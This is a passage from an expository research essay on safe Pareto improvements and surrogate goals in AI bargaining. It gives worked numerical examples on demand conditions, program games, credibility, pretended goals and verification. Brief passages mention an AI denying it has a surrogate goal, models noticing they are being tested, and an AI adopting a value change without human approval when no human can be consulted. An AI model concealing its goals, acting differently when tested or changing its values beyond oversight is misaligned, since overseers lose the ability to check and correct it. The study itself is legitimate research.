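B might also leave out the clause and still demand 90%, because it takes A's clause as a sign of weakness. A's condition doesn't help here, since B was never going to renegotiate. Whether A should add the clause then depends on what it believes about opponents who opt out.

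Even if both sides want to renegotiate, they may insist on different terms. Two countries could hold a lottery for a territory instead of fighting over it. The stronger country might accept only a lottery that matches its chance of winning the war, while the weaker one accepts only a coin toss. If neither gives way, they fight, even if the war is so destructive that both would have preferred either lottery. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem.

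A surrogate goal can lead to the same kind of dispute. The business owner might offer a cost ratio of 1.01, and the competitor might announce that it will keep threatening to run advertisements until the ratio is 1.25. By using the surrogate, the competitor gains about $0.60 per threat at 1.01 and $12 at 1.25. The owner avoids an average loss of $1,200 per threat at either ratio, so it makes sense to accept 1.25 unless the larger discount would attract many more threats. Selection is a smaller problem when every version on offer removes the worst outcome.

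### Three conditions on demands

The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes three senses in which an agent's demands might stay the same, though its formal definitions of them are provisional.

- Demand preservation: the modified strategy makes the same demands as the strategy that the agent modified. A's clause has this property, because A demands 50% with or without it.
- Participation independence: the agent's strategy is demand-preserving, and the agent would have chosen the same underlying strategy if the other party had not joined.
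- Foreknowledge independence: the agent's strategy is demand-preserving, and the agent would have chosen the same underlying strategy if it had believed, before setting its demands, that the other party would not join.

Demand preservation is the weakest of these conditions because the agent may have picked a more aggressive strategy to modify. The other two conditions concern that choice of strategy. An agent can meet one of them without meeting the other when it has to set its demands without knowing whether the other party will join. The agenda's example is an agent that demands 60% whether or not its counterpart joins, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that the counterpart wouldn't.

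Some numbers show how this could happen. Say the whole resource is worth 100 and the counterpart always accepts a demand for 50%, but accepts a demand for 60% only three times in four. War is worth 0 to the agent, and the milder conflict that replaces it if both sides join is worth 30. If the agent knew that its counterpart would not join, a demand for 60% would be worth 0.75 × 60 = 45, so it would demand 50%. If it is 90% confident that the counterpart will join, the same demand is worth

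0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 0.9 × 30 = 51.75

and the agent demands 60%. It does so even when the counterpart turns out not to have joined, so it satisfies participation independence and violates foreknowledge independence.

The argument for participation independence is that the counterpart has nothing to gain by staying out. It faces a demand for 60% either way, and if it joins, refusing the demand leads to something milder than war.

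But the counterpart is worse off than it would have been without the SPI, when it would have faced a demand for only 50%. The chance of war also rises from zero to 2.5%, because the counterpart stays out one time in ten and rejects the demand one time in four, and war follows when it does both. Foreknowledge independence prevents this, because the agent makes the demands it would have made if it couldn't rely on the SPI. If other AIs then refuse to take part, the developers have at least not made conflict with them more likely.

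Foreknowledge independence is the disputed condition. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that some researchers consider it important, but finds the precise argument for it less clear. The example suggests that it matters most to whoever decides whether to introduce SPIs, while participation independence matters to a counterpart facing an agent whose demands it can no longer influence. The difference between the two conditions also depends on the agent not knowing beforehand whether the counterpart will refuse. If the counterpart could publicly refuse beforehand, the agent would lower its demand to 50%, so the counterpart would benefit from refusing and the agent would violate participation independence as well.

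### A proof for agents that read each other's code

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) proves that under certain assumptions each party prefers to take part. In the paper's model, players submit computer programs that can read each other's code before acting. Each player chooses the program that seems best given its beliefs about what the other will submit, and those beliefs may be wrong.

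Their running example is a game in which two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, no meeting takes place and both people get 0. Each person may expect the other's assistant to give way, and so tell their own to insist on their favourite slot. If both do this, they both get 0.

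A renegotiating program starts from such a default strategy. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates and, if so, works out the outcome if both followed their defaults. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, such as slot 3, they carry it out. In every other case, the program follows its default.

Adding renegotiation to a default can't hurt a player as long as nobody responds to it by bargaining harder. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, or proposes something different, the outcome is the same as before. If the proposals match, both players do at least as well. The first result is therefore that each player weakly prefers to renegotiate, whatever its default. A player might be indifferent, in which case DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that it renegotiates.

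The programs still have to propose the same improvement, so the selection problem remains. To reduce it, each program in the second result announces a set of improvements it would accept, and this set can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under similar assumptions, each player is willing to include enough outcomes to guarantee both players at least their worst efficient payoff. An outcome is efficient if no alternative would make one player better off without making another worse off. In the meeting game, the worst efficient payoff is 1 for each person, so both are sure to do at least as well as in slot 3.

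The guarantee is valuable when conflict would be terrible. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* gives the example of mutually assured destruction, where both sides avoid annihilation if each would rather yield to any demand. But one side's worst efficient outcome may be giving the other everything it asks for. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that renegotiation guarantees nothing better, because a player who expects to get its favourite outcome may refuse any compromise that gives the other side more than this minimum.

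### Opponents who opt out

Both results depend on what players believe about punishment. The first requires each player to be certain that a program which doesn't end up renegotiating with it will treat it exactly as if it had submitted its default. DiGiovanni and colleagues find it implausible that an opponent would do otherwise, since the renegotiating program treats such an opponent just as the default would. The second result similarly assumes that if one player adds its minimum acceptable outcomes to its set, the other won't respond by withdrawing outcomes the first would have preferred.

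The Center on Long-Term Risk gives another reason to believe this. A player can limit the milder fallback to opponents who don't bargain harder against users of SPIs. An opponent who did bargain harder would lose the protection that made doing so attractive.

One objection, which the agenda credits to James Faville and Lukas Finnveden, is that opponents may not look at such details. An AI that promises to drop its demand whenever it sees an incompatible commitment gives others a reason to make them. To avoid such exploitation, an AI might ignore most of what it could learn about its opponent and check only something crude, such as whether the opponent uses SPIs at all. If it thinks that SPI users are generally more likely to back down, it may opt out and demand more from all of them, however carefully they wrote their conditions.

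How much this matters depends on how many others take part. Suppose a quarter of an agent's encounters end in conflict, and the fallback is worth 30 more to it than war. If 30% of counterparts take part, the fallback is worth an average of 0.3 × 0.25 × 30 = 2.25 per encounter. If the other 70% each took an extra 10 from agents that use SPIs, the agent would lose an average of 7, and it would be worse off overall if more than about a third of them did so. If 90% of counterparts take part, the agent gains an average of 6.75 from the fallback and loses at most 1 to the rest. An agent can therefore benefit from taking part despite a small chance of harsher treatment, even though the proof assumes certainty, but the first agents to adopt SPIs would face the most risk.

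Finnveden raised another objection, about how the second proof constructs its programs. The modified program offers its fallback to anyone who uses the right kind of renegotiation, however aggressively they use it. In the meeting game, the assistants might have agreed to toss a coin between slots 1 and 2, which is worth 2 to each person. The second person could insist on slot 2 instead. If the first assistant gives in with probability r and there is otherwise no meeting, insisting is worth 3r, which is better than the coin toss if r is above 2/3. If slot 3 is available as a fallback, insisting is worth

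3r + (1 − r) = 1 + 2r

and r only has to be above 1/2. At r = 0.6, offering slot 3 turns a second person who would have accepted the coin toss into one who holds out, and the first person's payoff falls from 2 to 1.

The obvious fix is to make the fallback conditional, so that the second person can have slot 3 only if the fallback would not have made them more demanding. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks this looks straightforward but has not yet confirmed that it works formally. Until then, the guarantee of a minimum payoff is less certain than the simpler result that players prefer to renegotiate in some way.

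### Commitments made one after another

The proofs also assume that players commit independently. As the Center on Long-Term Risk explains, this means each player must either believe that its own choice is negligible evidence about the other's, or disregard such evidence when choosing. Two copies of the same AI might not meet this condition even if they commit at the same moment, since a copy that decides to hold out has good reason to think the other is holding out too.

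The side that moves first can also try to influence the other. Before A has committed to anything, B might announce that it demands 80% and will not renegotiate, leaving A to choose between giving in and a doomsday device. DiGiovanni and colleagues note that moving first with an offer to renegotiate could reveal private information, for example by suggesting that the agent is especially afraid of conflict. They leave open when players would use SPIs in such settings.

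In unpublished work, the Center on Long-Term Risk has found that the core argument doesn't seem to need simultaneous commitments, though it has not yet checked this precisely. It also wants to consider AIs that respond both to a commitment and to the beliefs and decision theory behind it. Such an AI could treat a demand for 60% differently depending on whether its opponent chose that demand because it expected an SPI.

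### How much carries over to surrogate goals

The theorems cover arrangements that both sides join, and DiGiovanni and colleagues list one-sided SPIs among the open questions. Part of the reasoning still applies when only Alice adopts a surrogate goal. As long as she responds to death threats as before, the surrogate goal can hurt her only if it leads Bob to threaten her more often, demand more or treat her more harshly.

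Ruling out those reactions is harder to justify here. A surrogate goal deflects a threat only if the threatener learns about it first, so a player would normally adopt one before any threat is made. Bob might conclude that anyone who adopts a surrogate goal must be afraid of threats. The theorems also assume that both players know all the payoffs, but threateners often have private information about what they stand to lose.

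A more basic difference is what each side gets from a conflict. In the second theorem, the outcomes a player adds never give the opponent more than the opponent's worst efficient payoff, unless the opponent was already getting more. So if the offer is properly conditional, the opponent has little reason to provoke a conflict just to reach the fallback. An executed surrogate threat breaks this limit, because Alice does better by her original goal when Bob makes the sphere than when she pays him.

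This is the same temptation the merchant faces with unarmed bandits, and it disappears only if whoever decides whether to refuse really minds the sphere. The case for a one-sided surrogate goal therefore depends less on the theorems than on who makes the bargaining decisions and when.

### Better than the default is not best

So far the question has been whether a party would rather modify its strategy than leave it alone. Oesterheld's post *A gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* raises a different problem. As the Center on Long-Term Risk describes it, an SPI may improve on everyone's default strategies and still be worse for someone than a strategy that is neither a default nor a modified default.

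In Oesterheld and Conitzer's formal theory, principals by default tell their representatives to play the original game as well as they can. The theory shows that some other instructions are better, but this comparison doesn't rule out a principal telling a representative never to concede. The later paper *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) considers a principal who chooses which game a group of agents will play from a given set. This allows for more options, but the paper still doesn't examine options outside the set.

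The business owner's choices illustrate the gap. Conceding costs the owner $700, and hostile advertisements cost $2,000. The table shows the owner's average loss for each threatener who would have made a threat under the old policy. Some may still make the threat even if the owner's policy is never to concede, because they don't know about the policy or don't believe it.

| Bargaining policy | No surrogate goal | Threateners use the surrogate |
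|---|---|---|
| Concede 40% of the time | $1,480 | $280 |
| Never concede, 10% threaten anyway | $200 | $0 |
| Never concede, 80% threaten anyway | $1,600 | $0 |

Adding a surrogate goal to the old policy cuts the loss from $1,480 to $280. But if only 10% of threateners would go ahead against an owner who never concedes, never conceding costs $200 without any surrogate goal. The owner can accept that the surrogate goal improves on the old policy and still reasonably ask why the old policy should be the starting point.

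### Splitting the decision

Oesterheld proposes treating this as two decisions, an approach he calls decision factorization. The owner first decides whether to adopt a surrogate goal, then decides how to bargain. In the table, the first decision is a choice of column and the second a choice of row. The owner does better in the right-hand column in every row, so they should adopt the surrogate goal whichever bargaining policy they choose next. They no longer have to choose between the surrogate goal and never conceding, because they can do both.

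The Center on Long-Term Risk describes the work of DiGiovanni and colleagues as another way to bridge the gap. They look for a modification that improves on any strategy a player might have chosen, including a commitment never to concede, rather than starting from one kind of default.

Splitting the decision creates a problem because the first choice can affect the second. An owner who looks only at the right-hand column will never concede, even if 80% of threateners would go ahead anyway. If threateners respond by going back to advertisements, the owner loses $1,600, which is more than the old policy cost before the surrogate goal.

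This is why Oesterheld says that an agent should adopt the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments. If the agent already minds the burning of money as much as the advertisements, the figures in the left-hand column apply whichever threat it faces. It will commit to never conceding if 10% of threateners would go ahead, because $200 is less than $1,480, and will keep the old policy if 80% would, because $1,480 is less than $1,600. It would have made the same choices without a surrogate goal. Threateners who understand this won't expect the surrogate goal to make the agent tougher, so they have no reason to punish the agent for adopting it.

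Foreknowledge independence essentially requires choosing the row based on the left-hand column. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore thinks surrogate goals are more likely to have to come first if that condition turns out to be necessary. But a principal who can choose a row and a column together, and expects to get away with it, will still prefer the $0. A well-designed agent could justify its surrogate goal by splitting the decision, but this doesn't give every principal a reason to split it.

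Putting the surrogate goal first also requires that no earlier commitment prevents it. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval, as a precaution against misalignment. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could avoid this by allowing an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult a human.

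## How an outsider could come to believe the goal is real

An agent that adopts a surrogate goal before anything else, and then keeps its old bargaining policy, still gets no protection if threateners don't believe the goal is real. As Baumann points out, Bob may or may not believe in Alice's surrogate goal, whether it is real or a pretence.

The table shows the four cases for the business owner, with the same costs and 40% concession rate as before. An agent with a real surrogate goal treats burning $80 like $100 of advertisements, while an agent that only pretends to have one ignores threats to burn money.

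| Surrogate goal | Does the threatener believe in it? | Threat | Owner's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Yes | Burn $80 | $280 |
| Pretence | Yes | Burn $80 | $0 |
| Real | No | Run advertisements | $1,480 |
| Pretence | No | Run advertisements | $1,480 |

A successful pretence is best for the owner, because the agent can safely refuse every demand. But Baumann warns that the threatener might see through it and threaten the original goal instead. Repeated refusals also make the pretence less believable. An agent with a real goal refuses four burning threats in a row about 13% of the time, and ten in a row less than 1% of the time, so threateners who share information will eventually notice an agent that never gives in.

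However, the owner does at least as well by pretending to have the goal as by actually having it, whatever the threatener believes. A threatener who realizes this has reason to doubt sincere owners too.

### A real goal that the threatener doubts

Baumann claims that Alice is no worse off if she really has the surrogate goal but Bob thinks it is a ruse. This depends on her still responding properly to death threats. She normally would, because killing her would not create any spheres. V adds the same amount to her utility whether she pays or refuses, so she makes the same choice as she would without the surrogate goal.

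This is correct as long as paying doesn't affect the spheres either. Suppose Bob threatens to kill Alice unless she hands over her stock of platinum. She would hand it over if she had only U, but under U′ she may refuse because she is afraid that someone will make a sphere out of it. If she refuses, she dies for a goal that Bob never believed was real.

The argument also covers only one threatener at a time. Suppose a competitor doubts the owner's surrogate goal and threatens to run advertisements as before, while a second person, who would never dare to run them, believes in the surrogate goal and threatens to burn money. The owner loses $1,480 on average to the first threat and another $280 to the second. Alice could also end up worse off if she relied on the surrogate too early, for example by dismissing her bodyguard because she expected Bob to threaten spheres instead. So a doubted surrogate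 goal is usually harmless, but only if it attracts no new threats and Alice keeps her other defences.

### Why ordinary behaviour is weak evidence

People mostly learn what others value by watching what they do. Baumann notes that if someone often acts to avoid death, that is strong evidence that they care about survival. An outsider can learn of Alice's wish to survive in this way, but not of her dread of spheres, because non-interference keeps it from showing in what she does.

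Bayes' rule makes the problem precise. If Bob sees some behaviour B, then

odds after B = odds before B × P(B | the goal is real) / P(B | the goal is a pretence)

Bob can get evidence that Alice values her life by watching her cross roads. Suppose she looks before crossing 99% of the time if she values her life and 50% of the time if she doesn't. Each time Bob sees her look, the odds that she values her life go up by a factor of 1.98. If she looks at ten crossings in a row, the odds go up by a factor of about 930, enough to raise his confidence from 1% to 90%.

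For the sphere, non-interference means both probabilities are the same, so the ratio is 1. If Bob starts out 10% confident that Alice minds spheres, he is still 10% confident after watching her for ten years. His confidence may even fall if he doesn't know that her goal is designed not to interfere. Suppose he thinks that someone who really minded spheres would have a 20% chance of doing something visible about them each year, and that a pretender would do nothing. If he sees her do nothing about them for five years, his confidence falls from 10% to about 3.5%.

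That is nowhere near enough. As before, the competitor has to be about 95% confident that the goal is real before it prefers threatening to burn $80. If it starts at 50%, it needs evidence about 18 times as likely to come from a real goal as from a pretence.

### What a costly display would buy

Baumann suggests that an agent might spend some resources on the surrogate goal to make it credible, and adds that this introduces another trade-off. For instance, Alice could buy up the moulds for casting spheres. If a sincere agent would do this 90% of the time and a pretender 30% of the time, each purchase triples the odds that Alice is sincere. Three purchases, if each is independent evidence, would raise Bob's confidence in her sincerity from 50% to 96%.

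But it isn't obvious why pretenders would be deterred. In the business example, an owner with a real goal saves $1,200 per threat when the threatener believes in it, because the average loss falls from $1,480 to $280. A pretender saves the full $1,480. A pretender would therefore pay more for credibility than a sincere owner, and any display expensive enough to deter pretenders costs more than a real goal is worth. More generally, if the agent gives in with probability p, and the owner loses c from a concession and h from an executed default threat, credibility is worth (1 − p)h to a sincere owner and pc + (1 − p)h to a pretender.

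Repeated threats can reverse this. Suppose threateners stop believing an agent after it refuses four burning threats in a row. A pretender then saves $1,480 four times, or $5,920 in total. A $6,000 display would not be worth it to a pretender, but it could be to a sincere owner who expected ten threats and so could save up to $12,000. The owner would still take a risk, because an agent with a real goal has a 13% chance of refusing the first four threats.

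Giving in to a surrogate threat is persuasive evidence that an agent has the surrogate goal. An agent that was only pretending could also give in, but if it gave in to 40% of burning threats, it would be doing exactly what the threatener wants. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an agent can deflect threats without changing its preferences broadly, as long as it responds to surrogate threats in the right way. Bob therefore only needs to expect Alice to give in as often as someone who dreaded spheres would, even if he isn't convinced that she dreads them.

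Baumann would prefer to avoid the trade-off altogether, by building AI systems whose goals are transparent to everyone.

### When threateners judge by the population

A threatener often knows nothing about the person it is threatening. In the fight Baumann imagines, the opponent expects a punch in the face to work because everybody hates being punched. If the victim claims to mind a tap on the chest more, the opponent has only the victim's word that they are an exception.

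Suppose the competitor can't tell one owner's agent from another's, and knows only what share of agents have a real surrogate goal. It then threatens to burn $80 only if that share is above about 95%. In a town of a thousand businesses, one owner who adopts the goal raises the share by a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little to change the threat. The first several hundred owners to adopt the goal would go to the trouble of setting it up without getting any protection from it.

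Baumann concludes that in such circumstances nobody can really introduce a surrogate goal alone. All or a large fraction of the population would have to endorse the goal and react accordingly, which may be a very difficult coordination problem. Baumann thinks this could partly explain why we rarely see surrogate goals in practice.

How serious the problem is depends on how much the threatener learns about its target. Someone in a fistfight with a stranger has no time to research them, but a competitor planning an advertising campaign can read about its target first. AI agents may also belong to smaller and more uniform populations than people do. If threateners can recognise a particular product, what matters is the share of that product's users who have the surrogate goal, and its developer can give all of them the same one at once. This would work only while nearly all users left the goal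 switched on, but each of them would save $280 per burning threat by secretly switching it off.

### The wish to keep the goal secret

Once the goal is real, Alice has a reason to keep it secret. She now dreads the sphere, and Baumann notes that revealing this might lead to threats.

The motive to publicise the goal is weaker if Bob is going to threaten her anyway. In the business example, an agent with a real surrogate goal minds the burning of $80 as much as the advertisements. By its new standards, the average threat is as bad as a loss of $1,480 whichever target the threatener chooses, so it has no reason to prefer either target. If publicity brought even 10% more threats, the loss by those standards would rise to $1,628, and the agent would rather keep the goal quiet. The owner, who doesn't mind the burning, would still want to publicise it, because the loss by the original standards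 would fall from $1,480 to $308.

A late announcement is suspicious because a pretender wants everyone to hear about the surrogate goal, while an agent that really has one may prefer silence. If pretenders announce the goal 90% of the time and sincere agents 30% of the time, an announcement lowers the threatener's confidence that the goal is real from 50% to 25%.

Baumann therefore recommends that Alice tell people about the change before she makes it, while she still cares only about her original goals and has good reason to want Bob to know. Announcing early solves the problem of her motives but does little to ease Bob's doubts, because a sincere planner and a pretender would both be glad to announce, and so the announcement alone is no evidence either way. It does give Bob the chance to watch what happens next, if any of it is observable.

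Baumann also suggests giving an AI system its surrogate goal from the start. The developer can then publicise the goal without dreading the surrogate outcome. The AI may still have a reason to deny having the goal when a stranger asks whether it would mind someone burning money, so the developer would have to make it answer such questions truthfully or make sure that threateners don't have to rely on its answers.

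### Hidden commitments

Economists have studied a similar problem since the early 1990s. A company might gain by giving its manager an incentive to be aggressive, if this scares off competitors. But competitors usually can't read the manager's contract, so economists have asked whether a hidden contract can influence them.

The business example can be modelled as a small game. The owner either adopts a surrogate goal or only pretends to, and the threatener chooses which threat to make. Each cell lists the owner's payoff first.

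| | Threaten to burn $80 | Threaten to run advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Real surrogate goal | −$280, $152 | −$1,480, $140 |
| Pretence | $0, −$80 | −$1,480, $140 |

If the threatener can see the owner's choice, the owner adopts a real goal and the threatener threatens to burn money. Both do better than they would with advertisements. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume this kind of visibility in their formal theory, where the parliaments give binding instructions and each commission can see the other's instructions.

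When the threatener cannot see the owner's choice, the owner is better off pretending to have the surrogate goal if there is any chance that the threatener will threaten to burn money. But if the owner pretends, the threatener is better off with advertisements. The threatener therefore runs advertisements in every Nash equilibrium, and the owner loses $1,480, the same amount as without surrogate goals.

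Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, showed quite generally that if contracts are hidden, a game between hired agents has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes as the game between their principals. The result requires everyone to know that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and that some contract solves the ordinary problems between them, such as getting the agent to work hard. Katz thought that these conditions typically fail. When they fail, a contract might contain terms that the principal needs anyway, for instance to share risk with the agent, and these terms can credibly commit the agent as a side effect.

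A surrogate goal benefits little from this exception. Making an AI averse to platinum spheres serves no ordinary business purpose, and non-interference more or less guarantees that it never will. A surrogate goal that was also useful in everyday work would be easier to believe in, but it would change the agent's everyday behaviour.

Katz's result also doesn't cover cases where outsiders can see that someone has hired an agent but can't see the contract. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) studies a game in which a proposer makes a responder either a low offer, which gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, or a high offer, which reverses these amounts. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Acting alone, the responder would accept a low offer, so the proposer makes one. But the responder can pay to hire an agent, whose contract rewards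 either refusing low offers or accepting every offer. If the proposer can see that the contract rewards refusing low offers, it makes the high offer.

When the contract is hidden, the responder hires an agent in some equilibria but not in others. Koçkesen and Ok argue that the equilibria with hiring are more reasonable. The responder would hardly pay for an agent who accepts low offers, so a proposer who sees that the responder has hired one should infer that the contract is tough and make the high offer.

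Bob can't use the same reasoning to conclude that Alice wouldn't go to the expense of adopting a surrogate goal unless she meant it. Once the proposer makes the high offer, a tough agent and a soft one both accept it, so the responder gains nothing by having secretly chosen the soft one. A surrogate goal, by contrast, costs its owner $280 on average every time it deflects a threat, since the agent still gives in 40% of the time. An owner who visibly pays to set one up may therefore just as well be paying for a convincing pretence.

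*Unobservable contracts as precommitments* extends the analysis to sequential games in which both sides can sign hidden contracts. These contracts can support any Nash equilibrium outcome of the original game that gives each player more than they could guarantee themselves, and some of these outcomes are better for both. But deflection is not a Nash equilibrium outcome under the owner's original payoffs, because an owner who faced only threats to burn money would always refuse.

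The same pressure appears when preferences spread by success instead of by choice. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) models a population whose members meet at random and play a game according to their preferences, and the preferences that earn higher material payoffs spread. A stable outcome must be efficient if players can see each other's preferences, and must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs if they can't. In the business example, this suggests that owners with hidden surrogate goals would become rarer and pretenders, who lose $280 less per burning threat, would become more common, until threateners went back to advertisements.

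The model is only a rough guide here, because threateners and their targets play different roles and owners can choose their agents deliberately. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* also criticises such models for assuming that agents always play a Nash equilibrium given their preferences. An AI could instead follow a fixed policy of giving in to 40% of burning threats, regardless of its preferences. But a hidden policy would be just as tempting to drop as a hidden preference.

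### Commitments that outsiders can partly see

In most real cases, a threatener has some ability to tell a real goal from a pretence, but not a perfect one. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the observation can remove the whole advantage of committing first. A threatener who can nearly always tell the difference may therefore behave very differently from one who always can.

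Suppose a test reports correctly 95% of the time whether the owner's surrogate goal is real. If the threatener is sure that owners adopt real goals, it will dismiss a report of pretence as an error and threaten to burn money anyway. The report then makes no difference, so the owner might as well pretend. In the only equilibrium without randomisation, the threatener therefore always chooses advertisements. Kim objects to this kind of reasoning in *Proposing New Equilibrium Concepts in Dynamic Games with Noisy Signals*, arguing that observers should start to doubt a prediction about the other player when they see something that would be very unlikely if it were true. Kim shows that the first mover's advantage can return if players are allowed to doubt predictions in this way.

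The value of commitment can also return without changing the theory. Van Damme and Hurkens's *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) showed that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out randomised choices. When the noise is small, his example always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome under perfect observation. The business game has one too, in which the owner adopts a real goal 99.7% of the time and otherwise pretends. The threatener chooses burning whenever the test reports a real goal, and about 79% of the time when it reports a pretence. The owner loses about $292 on average, compared with $280 under perfect observation. The rare pretences give the threatener a reason to pay attention to the test.

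The equilibrium with advertisements still exists, and the mathematics of the game doesn't determine which equilibrium people would reach. Real people may be less sophisticated than Bagwell's players, which helps. If at least 21% of threateners believed the test result, the owner would do better with a real goal even if all the others assumed the goal was real and ignored the test. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* describes an experiment on a game like Bagwell's, with four versions that differed in signal quality. Experienced players' behaviour did not support his result.

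Threateners might also not bother to check whether the goal is real. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the first mover leaves both players with the same payoffs as if observation were impossible, because a player gains nothing by checking a move they already expect. But the paper finds that commitment regains its value when players are not fully rational.

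In the business game, fully rational players could still use a test that costs money. Suppose the threatener can pay $1 to find out for certain whether the surrogate goal is real. In one equilibrium, it checks about 19% of the time and otherwise threatens to burn money without checking. A pretender then has a 19% chance of facing advertisements. Pretending therefore costs $280 on average, exactly as much as having a real goal. The owner pretends only about once in 220 times. Occasional checks would therefore be enough if a reliable test exists and costs little compared with the $12 the threatener gains from a real surrogate goal.

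## Which commitments can be checked

In the business example, the competitor would want a test to establish four things about the owner's agent, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest.

1. The surrogate goal exists: the owner has really told or trained the agent to mind the burning of money.
2. The agent gives in to surrogate threats as often as to default threats.
3. Nothing overrides the agent, such as a private instruction to refuse this particular competitor, or a manager who vetoes concessions.
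4. The agent is no tougher than it would have been if surrogate goals had not been available.

If the goal is a written instruction, the owner can disclose it. Equal treatment is harder to check because the competitor has to measure it. With a concession rate of 40% and a cost ratio of 1.25, threatening to burn money is the better option only while the agent gives in to at least 37.9% of burning threats. A competitor with a copy of the agent could send it practice threats, but would need about 2,150 replies to shrink the usual 95% margin of error to the 2.1 points between those two rates. Collecting that many replies is feasible with an AI agent but not with a human negotiator.

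Practice threats can't rule out an override. An agent ordered to refuse every demand from 1 March would still pass every test in February. To be certain there is no override, the competitor would have to inspect everything that could affect the agent's decision, including the owner.

### What the agent would have done otherwise

Evidence about the agent's goal, its responses and its orders exists somewhere, even if the owner hides it. But there is no record of how often the agent would have given in if nobody had thought of surrogate goals. Suppose that without surrogate goals the owner would have used an agent that gave in to 60% of threats, but with them chose one that gives in to 40%, because refusing would no longer hurt the business. This agent treats both kinds of threat alike, so it passes every test of equal treatment, but the competitor's best threat is now worth $152 instead of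 $260.

The program games of DiGiovanni and colleagues avoid part of the problem, because anyone who reads a renegotiating program can compare what it demands from an opponent who joins the renegotiation with what it would demand from one who doesn't. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers agents' ability to verify this precisely important to the theory. Otherwise, each agent might worry that the other would exploit its offer of a compromise.

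Someone who reads an agent's code can check whether it satisfies participation independence, but the code doesn't show why the programmer chose a default demand of 60% instead of 50%. The reader therefore can't tell whether the programmer would have set a lower demand if renegotiation had never been possible.

The Center asks whether full delegation could remove the need to verify the counterfactual so precisely. The owner would give an AI a surrogate goal and let it do all the bargaining. An AI that minds burned money as much as hostile advertisements has no new reason to refuse threats, just as Alice has none once she dreads the sphere. The competitor would only have to verify the change of goals, and could infer the rest from the AI's incentives.

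Whether a competitor can check the commitment is still an open question, and much depends on how fully the owner delegates. An owner who tries out ten AIs and delegates to the toughest has already made a bargaining decision, and an owner who can dismiss the AI in the middle of a dispute hasn't given up control. The competitor would have to find out what the owner decided before the handover and what the owner can still do after it. That is a lot to check, but these are facts about what actually happened. The proposal also needs an AI that really has the surrogate goal. An AI that only responds to burning threats as if it minded them has no motive of its own to stay as lenient as before.

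### Code, copies, contracts and reputation

If an agent is a short program, reading its source code is the most complete way to check its commitments. A language model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of numerical weights, which nobody can read as a list of instructions.

A threatener could instead run a copy of the agent and see how it responds, which doesn't require understanding how the agent works. The threatener could also test some counterfactuals, for instance by telling the copy that its opponent has refused to use surrogate goals. However, the copy may notice that it is being tested, as language models sometimes do. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a January 2026 update to Petri, a tool for auditing language models' behaviour, that makes its scenarios more realistic for this reason. The owner may also regret handing over a copy, since the threatener could test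 demands on it to find the largest one the agent would accept.

The owner might also supply a copy that differs from the agent that answers real threats. Cryptography can address this. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a particular model and then prove that each response came from it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. If a reply normally costs a cent, the overhead is less than a dollar, which is negligible in a dispute over thousands. But the proof identifies only the model, not its goals, and the owner can still ignore the model's answer.

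Contracts and reputation penalize a broken promise afterwards, so nobody has to look inside the agent. If the two parliaments paid their commissions according to the payoffs of the modified game, as Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest, a court that can't observe a commission's motives could still read its pay scale.

Someone has to be able to tell when a promise has been broken. If the owner promises that the agent will give in 40% of the time, a single refusal doesn't show that the promise was broken, because an agent that keeps it still refuses 60% of the time. The owner could solve this by tying the decision to a public random draw, so that the agent must give in whenever a published number between 1 and 100 is 40 or lower. Everyone could then see whether the agent followed the rule, but the agent could no longer judge each threat on its merits. A court might also refuse to enforce a promise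 to give in to extortion, which would leave reputation as the only incentive to keep it.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) construct safe Pareto improvements entirely from promises of this kind, which they call ex post verifiable commitments. Other players or an outside observer can tell whether someone has kept such a promise by watching what happens in the game. By contrast, a principal who wants to make a representative's new utility function credible seems to need to be highly transparent about how the representative makes decisions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld think such transparency is unattainable when the decisions happen in the minds of people with a stake in the outcome.

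The simplest such promise is a promise not to do something. In one example, Alice, a lawyer, is negotiating a contract with Bob and can hide loopholes in the fine print. Bob protects himself by insisting on a simple contract, which is less useful to both. If Alice publicly promises their friends that she won't add loopholes, Bob can accept a more flexible contract. Each combination of demands then gives both of them exactly 1 more than before. Once Bob has accepted the flexible contract, Alice could gain between 1 and 3 by adding loopholes to the same demand, so their friends' disapproval has to outweigh that gain.

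The main example is a dispute between two countries, A and B, over a seaway that melting ice has made navigable. Each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making a diplomatic announcement. If only one sends its navy, it wins control, and if both do, they fight a damaging war. If both make announcements, they share control.

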